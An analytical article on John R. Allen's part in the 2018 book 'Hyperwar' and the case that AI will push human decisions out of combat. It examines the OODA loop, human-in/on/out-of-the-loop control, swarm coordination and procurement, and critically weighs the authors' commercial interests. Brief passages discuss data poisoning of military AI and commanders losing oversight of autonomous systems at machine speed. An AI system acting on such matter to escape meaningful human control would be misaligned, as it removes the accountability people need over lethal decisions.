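# John R. Allen's contribution to "Hyperwar: Conflict and Competition in the AI Century"

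## What is the book, and what part did Allen have in it?

*Hyperwar: Conflict and Competition in the AI Century* is a collection of short essays on artificial intelligence in war. SparkCognition, an AI company in Austin, Texas, published it in November 2018 under its own imprint, SparkCognition Press. Amir Husain, the company's founder and its chief executive at the time, led the project. Seven others contributed, including John R. Allen, a retired four-star general of the US Marine Corps who had commanded the NATO force in Afghanistan and who sat on SparkCognition's board. Allen and Husain together wrote the text that explains the title. They use "hyperwar" to mean conflict in which humans make almost no decisions, so the fighting runs at machine speed.

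It is not publicly known how much of the book Allen wrote. His contribution to the idea behind it is much better documented and began some years before the book.

### Publication and credits

SparkCognition released the book on 6 November 2018 at Time Machine, its annual conference on AI and future technology. Of the eight contributors it listed, three worked at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defence think tank in Washington (SparkCognition, 2018).

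| Contributor | Post in November 2018, and background |
|---|---|
| Amir Husain | Founder and chief executive of SparkCognition; author of *The Sentient Machine* |
| John R. Allen | Executive board member of SparkCognition; retired Marine general |
| Robert O. Work | Distinguished senior fellow at CNAS; former US deputy secretary of defense |
| August Cole | "Creative Foresight" at SparkCognition; co-author of the war novel *Ghost Fleet* |
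| Paul Scharre | Director of the technology and national security programme at CNAS; author of *Army of None*, on autonomous weapons |
| Bruce Porter | Chief science officer of SparkCognition; twice chair of computer science at the University of Texas at Austin |
| Wendy R. Anderson | General manager for defence and national security at SparkCognition; former Defense Department chief of staff |
| Jim Townsend | Adjunct senior fellow in the transatlantic security programme at CNAS |

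The company left out Allen's most prominent job, which by then was president of the Brookings Institution, one of the best-known American think tanks. Brookings had picked him in late 2017, Denver7 later reported.

Catalogues credit the book differently. WorldCat, the international library catalogue, lists *Hyperwar* (2018) under Husain's name alone. Audible credits all eight contributors, including Allen, as the audiobook's authors and gives the copyright to Husain. Neither lists an editor, so citations to "Husain" and to "Husain et al." refer to the same volume.

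The first edition ran to 170 pages and cost $12.99. AM Press published a new 176-page paperback on 23 January 2024, according to a bookseller's entry for Husain's *Hyperwar* (2024). Its description is nearly identical to the one on the 2018 back cover, and the audiobook, also released in 2024, carries a 2018 copyright. The reissue is therefore probably the old text in a new cover and unlikely to cover events after 2018. Husain stopped running SparkCognition at about the time of the reissue, according to AM Press' *New book by globally renowned serial entrepreneur chronicles the history of computers*, an announcement for another of his books.

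### What Allen wrote

The library record and the publishers' and booksellers' notices do not include a table of contents, so they do not show which chapters are credited to Allen. The only publicly available part of the book credited to him is *When machines will do the planning, executing, and adapting*, an extract in the Indian defence magazine *Force* under Husain's and Allen's names.

Almost every sentence of that extract had appeared in "On Hyperwar", an essay by the same two men that the U.S. Naval Institute (2017) published in its magazine *Proceedings* in July 2017. The extract reproduces the general forecast, the definition, and three of the four consequences that the authors draw, all from the middle of the essay. It stops before the fourth consequence, which concerns training, and omits two short stories about a destroyer under attack. The other changes are tiny. "Hyperwar" is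 now capitalized, and a sentence about the supply needs of robot soldiers has lost several words and no longer makes sense. Either the book's publisher or the magazine could have made that mistake.

The 2017 essay is therefore the best available guide to Allen's share of the argument, but it does not cover everything in the book. In *AI is Shaping the Future of War*, Husain (2021) recalled two scenarios from *Hyperwar* that are not in the essay: autonomous drones attacking oil installations, and air forces turning their existing conventional aircraft into autonomous drones. He wrote that "we outlined" the first scenario, and "we" could mean himself and Allen or the contributors in general.

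There is also no way to tell which of the two men wrote which parts of the joint text. Attributing the passages on command to the general and those on neural networks to the engineer would be a guess.

### How the idea reached the book

Allen's military career lasted nearly 38 years. He served in Iraq in 2007 and 2008 and was deputy commander of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. He also led both the International Security Assistance Force, NATO's mission in Afghanistan, and the US troops there. President Obama then made him special envoy to the international coalition against ISIS, the jihadist group that had seized parts of Iraq and Syria. That job was largely diplomatic, as Allen had to build the coalition from nothing and coordinate its military, economic and political efforts.

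Allen joined SparkCognition's board on 21 June 2016. The company's announcement (SparkCognition, 2016) was about computer security. In it, Allen spoke of cyber threats to critical infrastructure and called the company's work "a national asset". Neither he nor Husain mentioned autonomous weapons.

The two had probably begun to talk about them already. C4ISRNET's *Emerging hyperwar signals AI-fueled, machine-waged future of conflict* (2017), based on an interview with Husain that August, dates their first conversations on hyperwar to "a few years ago". They had been thinking separately about growing autonomy in war, Allen as a strategist and Husain as a computer scientist. Husain had spent years working on software that attacks and defends networks without a human operator, and one of their earliest discussions of hyperwar grew out of that shared interest.

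"On Hyperwar" followed in July 2017 and made the idea public. Over the next year and a half, Allen and Husain took it to military audiences. Allen led the committee behind a report on the future of NATO from the think tank GLOBSEC, which warned that the next world war could be a hyperwar (MeriTalk, *Does U.S. Have the AI Smarts for the Coming Hyperwar*, 2018). Husain presented the concept on a panel in San Diego on 8 February 2018 (AFCEA, *Hyperwar Is Coming Faster Than You Think*, 2018). That August, *Proceedings* published another article on the subject, the U.S. Naval Institute's *AI Will Change the Balance of Power*, about how autonomous systems would affect the military advantage of populous countries. The book came out three months later. In December 2021 the two men were still presenting the idea together, at a Defense Department seminar summarised in their *AI Will Change War* (2021).

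### The publisher's interest

SparkCognition sold AI to defence customers, and the book's message suited that business. In June 2017, shortly before "On Hyperwar" appeared, Boeing (2017) announced an investment in the company and named defence as one of the sectors SparkCognition served. Inside Defense reported that the Pentagon's innovation unit had given the company a contract for software to help the US Air Force plan and budget. According to Husain, the company was also testing AI in simulated air defence by groups of aircraft in 2018, when the book came out.

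Five of the eight contributors held posts at SparkCognition, among them the manager of its defence business. A sixth, Work, joined its advisory board in July 2019, and Husain said that Work would help to refine "our concept of Hyperwar" (SparkCognition, 2019). The company later set up a subsidiary for government customers and put Allen, Husain and Work on its board, as GovConWire's *SparkCognition Launches Government-Focused AI Subsidiary With DoD Vets as Board Members* reported. SparkCognition has since become Avathon, whose web page *Amir Husain* lists Allen and Husain as board members.

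None of this makes the argument wrong, because whether software can outpace a human commander depends on sensors, algorithms and missiles, not on who profits from it. If the conversations did begin before June 2016, the idea is older than Allen's seat on the board. Neither man hid the connection. The Naval Institute told its readers in 2017 that Allen was a SparkCognition director, and the company did the same when it launched the book.

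The interest matters most where the authors ask for trust, above all on how soon hyperwar will arrive and how urgently the United States should spend money on it. Husain said at the launch that the use of AI in warfare would soon "no longer be optional". That forecast was also a sales pitch, since he headed a company selling AI to the military. "On Hyperwar" had to satisfy the editors of a professional journal, but the book had no outside publisher. Nor were the eight contributors all independent, though Scharre and Townsend had no post at SparkCognition and Work did not yet have one.

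### An old word with a new meaning

Allen and Husain never claimed to have coined "hyperwar", though people often credit them with it. "This is not a new term," they wrote in 2017, and the sentence remains in the book extract. They said that in the Second World War the word conveyed that the war was global and that its many theatres were active at once. MeriTalk adds that it was later used for the combination of guided bombs, stealth aircraft and electronic weapons in the Gulf War of 1991. Neither they nor MeriTalk give an example from the period, so the evidence for the word's early history is thin, but it is enough to rule out a coinage in 2017. C4ISRNET correctly reported at the time that Allen and Husain had "redefined and adopted" the term.

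In their version, the size of the war no longer matters. They take "hyper" in its Greek sense of "over" or "above", because hyperwar exceeds earlier wars in speed and in how many things can happen at once. They formally define it as a conflict in which human decision-making is "almost entirely absent" from the OODA loop.

### The OODA loop and the human's place in it

John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, described combat as a cycle of four steps: observe, orient, decide and act (OODA). Each side repeats the cycle until the fight is over, and the faster side has a growing advantage because its opponent keeps reacting to a situation that has already changed. Husain points out that each step contains smaller loops, in which software or people filter information and pass on only what the next step needs, so a war consists of a vast number of loops running in parallel.

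For example, when missiles approach a warship, its radar detects a set of moving objects, which is observation. The crew or the ship's computers orient by working out which objects are missiles, which are decoys, and which will arrive first. They decide which interceptor to send against which missile, and they act by firing. Then they check the radar again to see what got through.

This cycle can run with three levels of human control. With a human *in* the loop, the ship fires only when an officer approves the shot. With a human *on* the loop, the ship fires by itself while the officer watches and can stop it. With the human *out* of the loop, the officer has no part in the engagement once the system is running.

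An invented example shows why speed pushes people from approving each shot to supervising. Suppose forty missiles will arrive within thirty seconds, and the officer needs three seconds to check and approve each shot. She can approve ten, and the other thirty missiles arrive unopposed. If she only supervises, the ship can engage all forty, but it must fire every three-quarters of a second, and she can hardly judge any single shot before the next one. She formally keeps a veto over each shot, but in practice she can only stop all the firing or let it all continue.

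Allen and Husain describe a case of this kind twice in their essay. In the first version, set in January 2018, a cyber attack blinds a US destroyer and locks its crew out of its defences before a swarm of autonomous weapons strikes. The sailors cannot react in the seconds they have, and the captain orders them to abandon ship. In the second, set in May 2027, the ship's AI detects and defeats the intrusion within microseconds. In under a second it concludes that the intrusion is the prelude to something larger, and within ten seconds it has sent the crew to battle stations. The captain puts on an augmented-reality headset, checks that his weapons are ready, and launches a counter-swarm with one sweep of his hand. From then on the defending drones choose their own targets and ignore the likely decoys. The ship takes three hits and loses some of its crew, but survives.

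The captain is in the loop only once, when he launches the counter-swarm. After that he can follow red and blue tracks on a display, but the authors never mention a way for him to call off a single attack, so for each interception he is on the loop at best and more likely out of it. He concludes afterwards that waiting for a human put the ship at risk nearly every time. "Almost entirely absent", in the definition, seems to mean an arrangement like this one, in which a person gives a broad order and machines make the thousands of choices that carry it out.

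Husain was more cautious in his interview with C4ISRNET a month later. He said the loop would become so tight that keeping humans in it would be almost impossible "in most places", but he expected that pulling the trigger might need a human for the foreseeable future, particularly in peacetime and low-intensity conflict. He also said that the decision to start a war rests with people.

The destroyer is a favourable case for taking people out of the loop, because her crew will die if the defence is slow and the weapons attacking her are unmanned. War on the Rocks' *Winter Isn't Coming, but HAL's Grandkids Are* starts from a similar scene, in which a ship's survival against a swarm depends on an algorithm. It then raises the question of whether the same standard should apply to both attack and defence, and whether a system that might kill a pilot, or a combatant in a crowded city, should be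 held to the same standard as one that destroys only unmanned machines.

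## How does Allen and Husain's argument for hyperwar work?

Allen and Husain argue that the rest of war will be automated like the destroyer's defence because software has four advantages over soldiers. A military can copy it cheaply, it can direct many units at once, it does not eat or sleep, and it can take on a new kind of mission without months of training. If they are right, a force that leaves these decisions to people will lose to one that automates them, so every serious military will have to do the same.

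### What counts as hyperwar

In the extract, Husain and Allen define hyperwar by the near-absence of human decisions, then infer that each OODA cycle will shrink to a "near-instantaneous response". These are separate claims. A naval mine goes off without any human decision at that moment, yet a minefield is hardly fast-moving war. Officers with excellent software could pick targets within minutes and still make every choice themselves.

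In his later uses of the word, Allen gradually shifted the emphasis from who makes the decisions to speed. West and Allen (2018), in *How artificial intelligence is transforming the world*, called war a "time competitive process" and used "hyperwar" for the speed that AI would bring to it, especially if software could launch autonomous weapons by itself. By December 2021, according to a seminar summary by NSI (2021), Allen was defining it as the acceleration of conflict through new technologies, which is broad enough that it would cover nearly every war since the invention of the telegraph. Husain stayed closer to the original meaning, describing in the same year a conflict so automated that it would "collapse the decision action loop" and eventually minimise human control over most decisions.

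In the NATO debate, "hyperwar" acquired yet another sense. *Future War NATO?*, which Lindley-French (2017) wrote with Allen and two other former commanders, imagines a naval battle against Russia in 2025. NATO holds out if it has invested in AI, quantum computing and drone swarms, and loses if it has not. When the paper came out, one of its co-authors told Canadian parliamentarians that hybrid, cyber and hyper warfare were parts of "a new escalation ladder", according to a transcript on openparliament.ca. In that sense, hyperwar is a level of hostilities, regardless of who makes the decisions.

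The older Gulf War sense of "hyperwar" did not involve automated decisions. *Hyperwar: The Legacy of Desert Storm* lists its features as surprise, intensity, lethality, decapitation, scope and mass. Allen and Husain added the removal of people from the decision loop, so the strict definition is the one to test.

### Command as software

A commander can make only so many decisions before their attention slips, so a military that wants more decisions must train more officers, which takes years. Software that can make one decision acceptably can make a million of them, running on as many processors as the military can buy and power. Husain and Allen infer that software can provide an essentially infinite supply of "tactical, operational, and strategic decision-making".

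Husain's 2021 article gives an example of how to use this capacity. Planners already use calculators to compare the overall strength of two forces. Husain would divide the battlefield into thousands of cells of space and time that change by the minute, more than any staff could keep up with. Software would compare the forces in each cell and search for the plan that does the most damage with the smallest force.

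This is a good task for a machine because the problem is well defined, at least if sensors have found every unit and the software knows what each is worth in combat. *Artificial intelligence in war* (2020), which Brookings published while Allen was its president, accepts that machines may replace human decision-makers where the problem is well defined and relevant data is plentiful. Many tactical problems nearly meet those conditions, but deciding whether to accept a truce does not, so the word "strategic" in the extract is the weakest part of the claim.

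Husain and Allen support their claim of human weakness with a single study, which they describe inaccurately. They credit the psychologist Daniel Kahneman with showing that a lack of glucose led judges to decide appeals incorrectly. Kahneman popularised the finding, but it came from a 2011 study of parole hearings by Jonathan Levav and two colleagues. Columbia Business School's *How extraneous factors impact judicial decisionmaking* reports that the researchers examined more than 1,000 rulings by eight experienced judges in Israel, made on 50 days over ten months. Two meal breaks split each day into three sessions. The judges granted parole in about 65 percent of cases just after a break. The rate then declined, sometimes to zero, and returned to 65 percent after the next break.

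The study showed that rulings drifted towards the status quo, which for a prisoner means staying in prison. It could not show that tired judges ruled incorrectly, because it had no independent measure of who deserved parole. Levav acknowledged that food might not be the only factor. National Geographic's *Justice is served, but more so after lunch* pointed out that the figures for the end of a session are based on fewer cases, and that on most days the rate did not quite reach zero.

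Critics later disputed the explanation. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard objected that the order of cases was not random, since prisoners without a lawyer, who win parole less often, tended to come last before a break. Favourable rulings also take longer, and in 2016 Andreas Glöckner showed with simulations that part of the drop would appear even with alert judges if they avoided starting a long case just before a meal.

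Volume is a stronger argument for hyperwar than fatigue, because no number of rested officers could work through Husain's grid. The case hardly depends on fatigue, since nobody doubts that people tire, and armed forces have long dealt with it by working in shifts.

The extract leaves out a risk of using many copies of one program. Suppose a hundred officers each misread a certain kind of radar track one time in twenty, independently of each other. On a typical night, about five of them get it wrong. Now replace them with a hundred copies of one program that has the same error rate, all looking at the same track. All hundred copies are wrong together on one night in twenty and right on the others. The average number of errors is the same, but the second force can lose everything in one night, and an enemy who learns which track fools the program can choose when that happens.

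Attackers can bring that about in more than one way. Texas National Security Review's *Policy Roundtable* describes data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the examples a program learns from, and brittleness, the tendency of narrow AI to fail in unfamiliar situations. This can also happen without an attacker. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (2019) warns of "normal accidents", the nearly inevitable failures of systems whose parts are densely connected, tightly coupled and opaque. Thousands of machine decisions with no person between them would form such a system.

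Corrections can be copied as easily as flaws. West and Allen note that what one automated vehicle learns can pass immediately to every vehicle of the same configuration. An army of people has to teach each unit separately, while a software force could fix a mistake everywhere overnight if someone notices it and enough of the force survives it. Running several different programs would also make shared failures rarer, but it would lose some of the low cost and coordination that made copying attractive.

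### Many actions at once

A small force can beat a larger one if it is stronger where the fight takes place and the enemy cannot bring help before the fight ends. Finding such a place means working out how the enemy might reinforce or resupply, and then choosing targets, routes and lines of fire for every unit. Husain and Allen expect machines to do all of this together, so that sensors and weapons gather, strike and scatter before the enemy can react. They write that a smaller force with perfect coordination will then "usually" win. In 2021 Husain went further, claiming that a small force under AI control could "always" outmass a much larger one at critical points.

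They give no numbers. The following illustration is not theirs, and it uses Lanchester's square law, a simple model of combat named after the British engineer Frederick Lanchester. The model assumes that every unit can fire at any enemy unit and destroys enemies at a steady rate. Each side's losses per minute then depend on how many enemies are still shooting. With equal weapons, and with A and B for the sizes of the two forces:

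dA/dt = −kB  and  dB/dt = −kA

Here k is the number of enemies that one unit destroys per minute. Multiplying the first equation by A and the second by B gives −kAB in both cases. A² and B² therefore fall at the same rate, so the difference between them stays constant. If A is the larger force and the fight continues until B is destroyed, the number of A's survivors is the square root of A² − B².

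Suppose 180 units attack 300. If they meet all 300 at once, they lose, and since 300² − 180² = 57,600, exactly 240 of the enemy survive. If they catch the 300 in three separate groups of 100, they win:

| Fight | Attackers at the start | Defenders at the start | Attackers left |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 180 | 100 | about 150 |
| Second | 150 | 100 | about 111 |
| Third | 111 | 100 | about 49 |

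The same result follows in one step from 180² − 3 × 100² = 2,400, whose square root is about 49. The weapons are identical in both cases, so the whole difference comes from how the 300 are arranged on the field. Husain and Allen have this large effect in mind.

It also depends on the enemy starting in at least three groups and staying divided. If the second and third groups join up after the first fight, 150 attackers meet 200 defenders and lose, with about 133 defenders left. If the enemy starts in two groups of 150 instead of three of 100, the attackers win the first fight and lose the second.

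Fast planning gets the attackers to each fight sooner, but how long the fight lasts depends on k, and therefore on the weapons. In the example, the third fight takes more than twice as long as the first because fewer attackers are left to shoot, and the last group of defenders can move during the first two fights. Husain and Allen do state that the enemy must be unable to reinforce in time. This condition is easier to meet with weapons that destroy a target with one shot, and harder to meet against a well-connected enemy.

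The argument also assumes that the enemy lacks equally fast machines. If the enemy has them, its 300 units can gather as quickly as the 180 can strike. To fight the concentrated 300 to a draw, each of the 180 would need to be about 2.8 times as effective as an enemy unit (the square of 300/180). Perfect coordination is therefore an advantage for the side that has it first or does it better. When both sides have it, numbers matter again, and the extract does not address that case.

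### Supply

Robots need no food or clothing, and a wrecked drone does not put a medical team in danger. Husain and Allen conclude that autonomous drones will mainly need energy and ammunition, and very little of either while they wait. A larger share of the force could then fight instead of handling supplies. Much of this is supported by a House Armed Services Committee document, according to which uncrewed vehicles can be cheaper because they need less life support, protection and live training, and a force can lose them "with little regret".

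However, the list of two resources is incomplete. Machines break down, and Husain's own company sold SparkPredict, a system for predicting such failures. In his 2017 interview with C4ISRNET, he urged the US government to fund AI for maintenance. Drones the size of a commercial quadcopter also cannot fly far, so somebody has to carry them close to the fight, charge them, arm them and repair the ones that return.

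Husain's cost figures from 2021 fit a more modest claim. He compared a $120 million jet that costs $44,000 per flight hour with a $2 million drone that might cost $2,000 per hour. Saving that much on missions a drone can fly would change a defence budget, but $2,000 an hour still pays for a good deal of support. Some of the support burden disappears with the crew, and the rest moves away from the front.

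### Adapting to a new mission

The fourth mechanism, "instant mission adaptations" in C4ISRNET's list, concerns training. Husain came closest to explaining it in the interview, where he said that training has long given rich countries an edge because it takes so much time and money. Algorithms could instead develop in simulation and go straight into real machines, so a weaker enemy could field highly skilled "pilots" that never tire. A force could then gain a new skill largely by loading new software.

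That adaptation happens before a mission. In the extract, Husain and Allen also expect machines to adapt during one, for example when the drones in a swarm rearrange themselves after losing a member. Programmers can foresee the need to close a gap in a formation, but recognising a kind of decoy that nobody has seen before is much harder, and brittle software fails at it.

The Australian Army Research Centre's *Tactically adaptable robotic autonomous systems and artificial intelligence (RASAI) capability* uses a less demanding definition of adaptability: the ability to modify a system between engagements, by means such as updating software, retraining models and swapping modular hardware. People remain part of that process, but it could still be far quicker than retraining a battalion, which is enough of an advantage even if the adaptation isn't instant.

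### Is deciding the slow part?

For a response to be near-instantaneous, every step of the OODA loop has to shrink. *Analysis of OODA Loop based on Adversarial for Complex Game Environments* (2022) assigns each of the four steps its own duration, and if the steps follow one another, a cycle lasts as long as their sum. For example, a ship might need 6 seconds to track a missile, 4 to identify it, 5 to choose and approve a response, and 15 for the interceptor to reach it. Software that identified and decided instantly would cut the cycle from 30 seconds to 21. Those nine seconds may well save the ship, but the response is still far from instantaneous, because a faster processor doesn't shorten the interceptor's flight.

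*Agile, Antifragile, Artificial-Intelligence-Enabled, Command and Control* (2021) traces the problem to Boyd's loop model, which omits system delays and so puts too much weight on speed. The faster side wins if all else is equal, but all else seldom is. The paper prefers the researcher Brehmer's version, which includes the delays.

Husain's picture of war as many parallel loops offers a good reply. Each interception still takes 21 seconds, but software can run forty at once, which the officer facing forty incoming missiles could not. Husain also told C4ISRNET that the United States could deploy more sensors than its analysts could keep up with, so AI would shorten the earlier steps too. On this account, automation raises the number of decisions per minute much more than the speed of each one. This supports the claims about command capacity and coordination well, but it is poor evidence that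 the loop shrinks to nothing.

Speed also helps little if the information is wrong, because a defence that reacts to a false track within microseconds only makes its mistake sooner. *Supremacy by Accelerated Warfare through the Comprehension Barrier and Beyond* (2018) shares much of Allen and Husain's outlook, and holds that a fast enough attacker leaves the slower side with no working decision loop. But it also warns that once events accelerate in cyber conflict, the observations entering the loop are likely to be inaccurate or false.

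The need to communicate also limits a swarm. Husain and Allen list delay and jamming among the weaknesses of today's remotely piloted drones, and they are right that a drone with its software on board can keep fighting without its pilot. However, the drones in a swarm coordinate by exchanging messages. If the enemy jams those messages, each drone can still attack alone, but the force loses the concentration that let 180 units beat 300.

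### The place left to people

In the C4ISRNET interview, Husain said that commanders could continue to supply intent and that the balance between people and machines would help decide a hyperwar. Reducing human control too far too soon would endanger transparency and safety, but keeping too much would leave a force vulnerable to an enemy that makes decisions faster.

This fits the definition if "almost entirely absent" refers to the number of human decisions rather than their importance, as with the captain who launches the counter-swarm. The American Security Project, a Washington think tank, interprets hyperwar this way in *Hyperwar: How Militarized AI is Transforming the Decision-Making Loop*, where machines make the tactical decisions and people still make the strategic ones. The infinite supply of strategic decisions in the extract does not fit this interpretation, unless Husain and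 Allen meant advice that a person may reject.

The essay that Allen and Husain published with the U.S. Naval Institute in August 2018 is harder to reconcile with the 2017 definition. They wrote that autonomous weapons alone do not define hyperwar. Its speed comes "in almost equal parts" from AI that analyses intelligence and AI that supports command decisions, and the weapons themselves may be semi-autonomous or under human control. But decision support leaves the choice to a person, so a war sped up in this way could count as hyperwar even if an officer approved every strike, which the 2017 definition rules out. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) uses Thunderforge, a Pentagon project, as an example of AI agents in military decision support. Thunderforge would count as part of hyperwar under the essay's broader definition but not under the strict one, which *Hyperwar* nevertheless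 kept.

The two could be successive stages. AI first provides analysis and decision support, the person who approves each action becomes the slowest part of the process, and commanders then delegate more to AI. Allen and Husain hint at this when they write that the acceleration may reach the point "where a human figures in the decision making". West and Allen expected commanders to delegate routine decisions and, "in special circumstances", key ones, and thought that where the West placed its humans in the loop would determine whether it could compete.

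If that is the argument, Husain's balance is likely to shift towards automation each time the enemy automates further, because how much human control a force can keep depends on how fast its enemy is. West and Allen recommended keeping "mechanisms for human oversight and control" over AI in general, but they did not explain how these would work at hyperwar speed. Husain hoped that machines, having no crew to protect, would take more risks to confirm a target before attacking it. That would spare civilians, but confirming a target takes time that, according to the rest of the argument, commanders do not have.

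*Meaningful human command* (2023) starts from the same problem. If decisions speed up and human thinking does not, people lose awareness of what the machines are doing, and with it their moral and legal responsibility. The paper proposes that commanders give directives in advance. Before a patrol, a captain might decide what his drones may attack, in what area and for how long, so that his one order to launch would reflect real judgement. But such directives cover only the situations that someone foresaw, and the software is most likely to go wrong in the others.

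## What does the book say about doctrine, forces and rivalry between states?

If machines make most decisions in war, a country's strength depends less on how many soldiers it can raise and more on its money, factories and software. Allen and Husain describe how this would affect rivalry between states in their August 2018 essay, "AI Will Change the Balance of Power". Other contributors discussed the effect on armed forces and their leaders, but their available statements come from outside the book. The chapters by Work, Scharre, Cole, Porter, Anderson and Townsend are not freely available.

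Those chapters probably do not form a single doctrine, meaning a military's agreed principles for how it fights. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who endorsed the book in SparkCognition's announcement, mentioned subjects as different as quantum computing and cyber operations. Andrew Carr, a reader on Goodreads, called the book a "grab bag of unrelated short essays".

It is also unclear whether Husain's *Hyperwar* reprints the August essay, since no table of contents is available. The U.S. Naval Institute did not mention a forthcoming book when it published the essay. The two overlap, since the aircraft conversions that Husain recalled from the book are also one of the essay's main examples. Without better evidence, the essay is best treated as a companion to the book rather than part of it.

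### Why population would count for less

Allen and Husain write that, nuclear weapons aside, the country that could field a larger force for longer has won most conventional wars. Analysts could therefore estimate a country's military potential by counting its able-bodied people. That count becomes less reliable once machines can analyse intelligence, support decisions and fight.

Allen and Husain expect autonomy to multiply the influence of small, rich states with large ambitions. The United Arab Emirates has projected power as far as Libya with hired forces and a few advanced weapons, and Qatar's opponents accused it of using the broadcaster Al Jazeera to undermine the region. Allen and Husain imagine almost crewless ships the size of helicopter carriers, carrying autonomous aircraft and guarded by underwater drones, and robotic factories that make the equipment. A state's power would then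 be limited by its ability to attract talent, acquire technology and invest.

A rough example, not from the book, illustrates the change. A state with a million citizens might put 50,000 of them in uniform, however rich it is. At $2 million per drone, the price Husain used in 2021, every extra billion dollars buys another 500 drones.

However, the United States and China can find the extra billions far more easily. Large populations still tend to produce large economies, so autonomy should help the Emirates most against bigger but poorer neighbours, and hardly at all against a great power. A small state that buys its software abroad also depends on the seller. The two examples, hired soldiers and a television channel, don't involve autonomous weapons, and they show that money could make up for a small population before AI played much part.

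Allen and Husain also expect autonomy to help groups with little money. Fighters in Yemen, Syria and Afghanistan have used cheap commercial drones as flying bombs and for reconnaissance, and ISIS dropped grenades from quadcopters in Iraq. With 3D printers, cheap electronics and open flight-control software, such groups could build better drones. In January 2018 unknown attackers sent thirteen armed drones against Russia's Hmeymim air base and its naval base at Tartus, both in Syria. The Russians stopped them with anti-aircraft guns and electronic warfare. Allen and Husain doubt that a single swarming algorithm controlled the drones. They ask what a larger, better coordinated attack would have done, since conventional air defences were not designed for many small aircraft flying low.

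The raid is good evidence that a poor force can reach a major power's base, but weak evidence about AI. Autonomy would help against only part of the Russian defence. A drone that steers itself has no control link to jam, but enough guns can still shoot it down.

Horowitz (2018) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* that whether AI favours rich states or poor insurgents depends on where the technology comes from. He compares AI to electricity or the combustion engine, because it has many uses and is not itself a weapon. If military AI stays close to commercial AI, it will spread quickly and nobody will keep a lead for long. If the important military uses need specialised defence research, or computing power that only the richest can afford, the strong will get stronger. Both could happen at once, with image recognition for quadcopters spreading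 widely while only rich states can afford fleets of robotic warships.

### New software for old weapons

Large states with ageing forces can also convert old aircraft into autonomous drones, as China has been doing with its J-6 and J-7 fighters, versions of the Soviet MiG-19 and MiG-21. Allen and Husain admit that nobody outside China knows what the drones are for. One guess is that they would form a first wave to saturate enemy air defences, and a more fanciful one is that they would be used in air-to-air combat.

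The first guess makes military sense even if the drones are poor aircraft. If an air-defence battery has forty missiles ready and fires two at each aircraft, twenty obsolete jets would empty it, and the modern aircraft behind them could attack while it reloads. The old jets only need to fly towards the target convincingly enough to draw fire.

Allen and Husain compare such conversions to the American JDAM kit, which turned unguided bombs into precise, satellite-guided ones. They add that machine learning can extend the range and accuracy of existing sonar by combining data from several sensors. A rival could therefore improve its forces without the long process of engineering a new weapon. But the method works best where the old hardware is already good enough, as with a bomb that only needs to land in the right place. Software cannot give a 1950s fighter the range or stealth of a modern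 one.

### Nuclear cover and mass surveillance

Allen and Husain use "nuclear umbrella" to mean a state's own arsenal, although the phrase usually refers to protection by an ally. They say North Korea learned from the fall of Saddam Hussein that nuclear weapons are the best protection against attack. They thought Iran would move quickly towards a bomb if the 2015 nuclear deal collapsed, and that Saudi Arabia, Turkey and perhaps the Emirates might follow. Each could then use conventional force more freely because its victims would hesitate to escalate against a nuclear power, an effect strategists call the stability-instability paradox.

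This part of the essay doesn't mention AI. The connection is presumably that autonomous weapons make the extra freedom less risky to use, since a state can strike a rival without endangering pilots whose death or capture would widen the crisis. That is plausible, but the argument depends mostly on the nuclear weapons.

Drawing on reports, Allen and Husain describe China's social credit system as a plan to score every citizen on online activity, purchases, protests and legal records. Only software could decide which of 1.4 billion people get a loan or board a plane, so they treat the system as a decision-action loop outside combat. Reports of the time exaggerated the system, which consisted largely of blacklists and local trials. Allen and Husain's main point still holds, which is that a state able to watch everybody all the time may not leave the room for dissent that exists when it can tap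 only a few thousand telephones.

Husain linked surveillance to military rivalry at a CNAS (2018) press briefing in March 2018, where he appeared with Work and Scharre. He said that if China deploys five million cameras, it gathers data it can use to train better AI. The United States could not do the same without violating its values, so he wanted public funding for other, equally valuable data sets.

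### Buying weapons like software

If software makes much of the difference between weapons, a military that takes years to buy it will always have outdated weapons. At the briefing, Husain said NATO officials had told him that their purchasing cycle lasts five to seven years. He estimated that AI goes through a revolution every 60 days, which would mean about forty generations in seven years. He also complained that certification is all or nothing. Under such a rule, changing a drone's target recognition means recertifying the whole drone, including its flight controls. Certifying each layer separately would let engineers update one without recertifying the others.

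In *A New Industrial Base Is Taking Shape. Call It the Military-AI Complex* (Defense One, 2019), Husain and Cole advised the Pentagon to learn from Amazon, which then had more than 100,000 robots at work, and from Facebook, which bought Instagram and WhatsApp instead of relying on its own rival products. "Data is also the new ammunition," they wrote. They expected automated supply and maintenance to give a decisive advantage, a claim that is less dramatic than the one about swarms and easier to act on. They also named SparkCognition as a possible pillar of the new defence industry.

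European allies were further behind. Anderson wrote in CNAS's *As AI Begins to Reshape Defense, Here's How Europe Can Keep Up* (2018) that defence companies there were comfortable using AI in manufacturing, but governments were still asking whether they could buy it, regulate it or ignore it. One guest at a Brussels dinner called AI "magic dust".

The commercial comparison is weak because a video game company can release a faulty game and repair it the next week, but a faulty weapon may by then have killed the wrong people. Scharre raised the problems of brittleness and misleading data at the same briefing, and testing helps a military find such faults before an enemy does. Certifying programs separately does not remove the problem, because a new targeting program may send untested commands to approved flight software. Fast purchasing is therefore much safer for software that predicts engine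 failures than for software that chooses targets.

The Pentagon has since moved in the direction Husain wanted. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) reports that it now favours "Other Transaction Authority" agreements, which cut red tape, as part of Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's push for an "AI-first" force. An expert told the magazine that they are also ideal for sweetheart deals. The Brennan Center for Justice's *The Business of Military AI* warns that industry leaders increasingly help shape the rules for buying, testing and overseeing technology in which they have a financial stake. Husain was in that position in 2018.

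### Work and the Third Offset Strategy

As deputy defence secretary, Work had already tried to reorganise American forces around AI. He promoted the Third Offset Strategy, an effort to regain a military lead through AI and autonomy. Its name refers to two earlier attempts to use technology to make up for the Soviet Union's larger forces, the first with nuclear weapons and the second with guided weapons and the networks that direct them.

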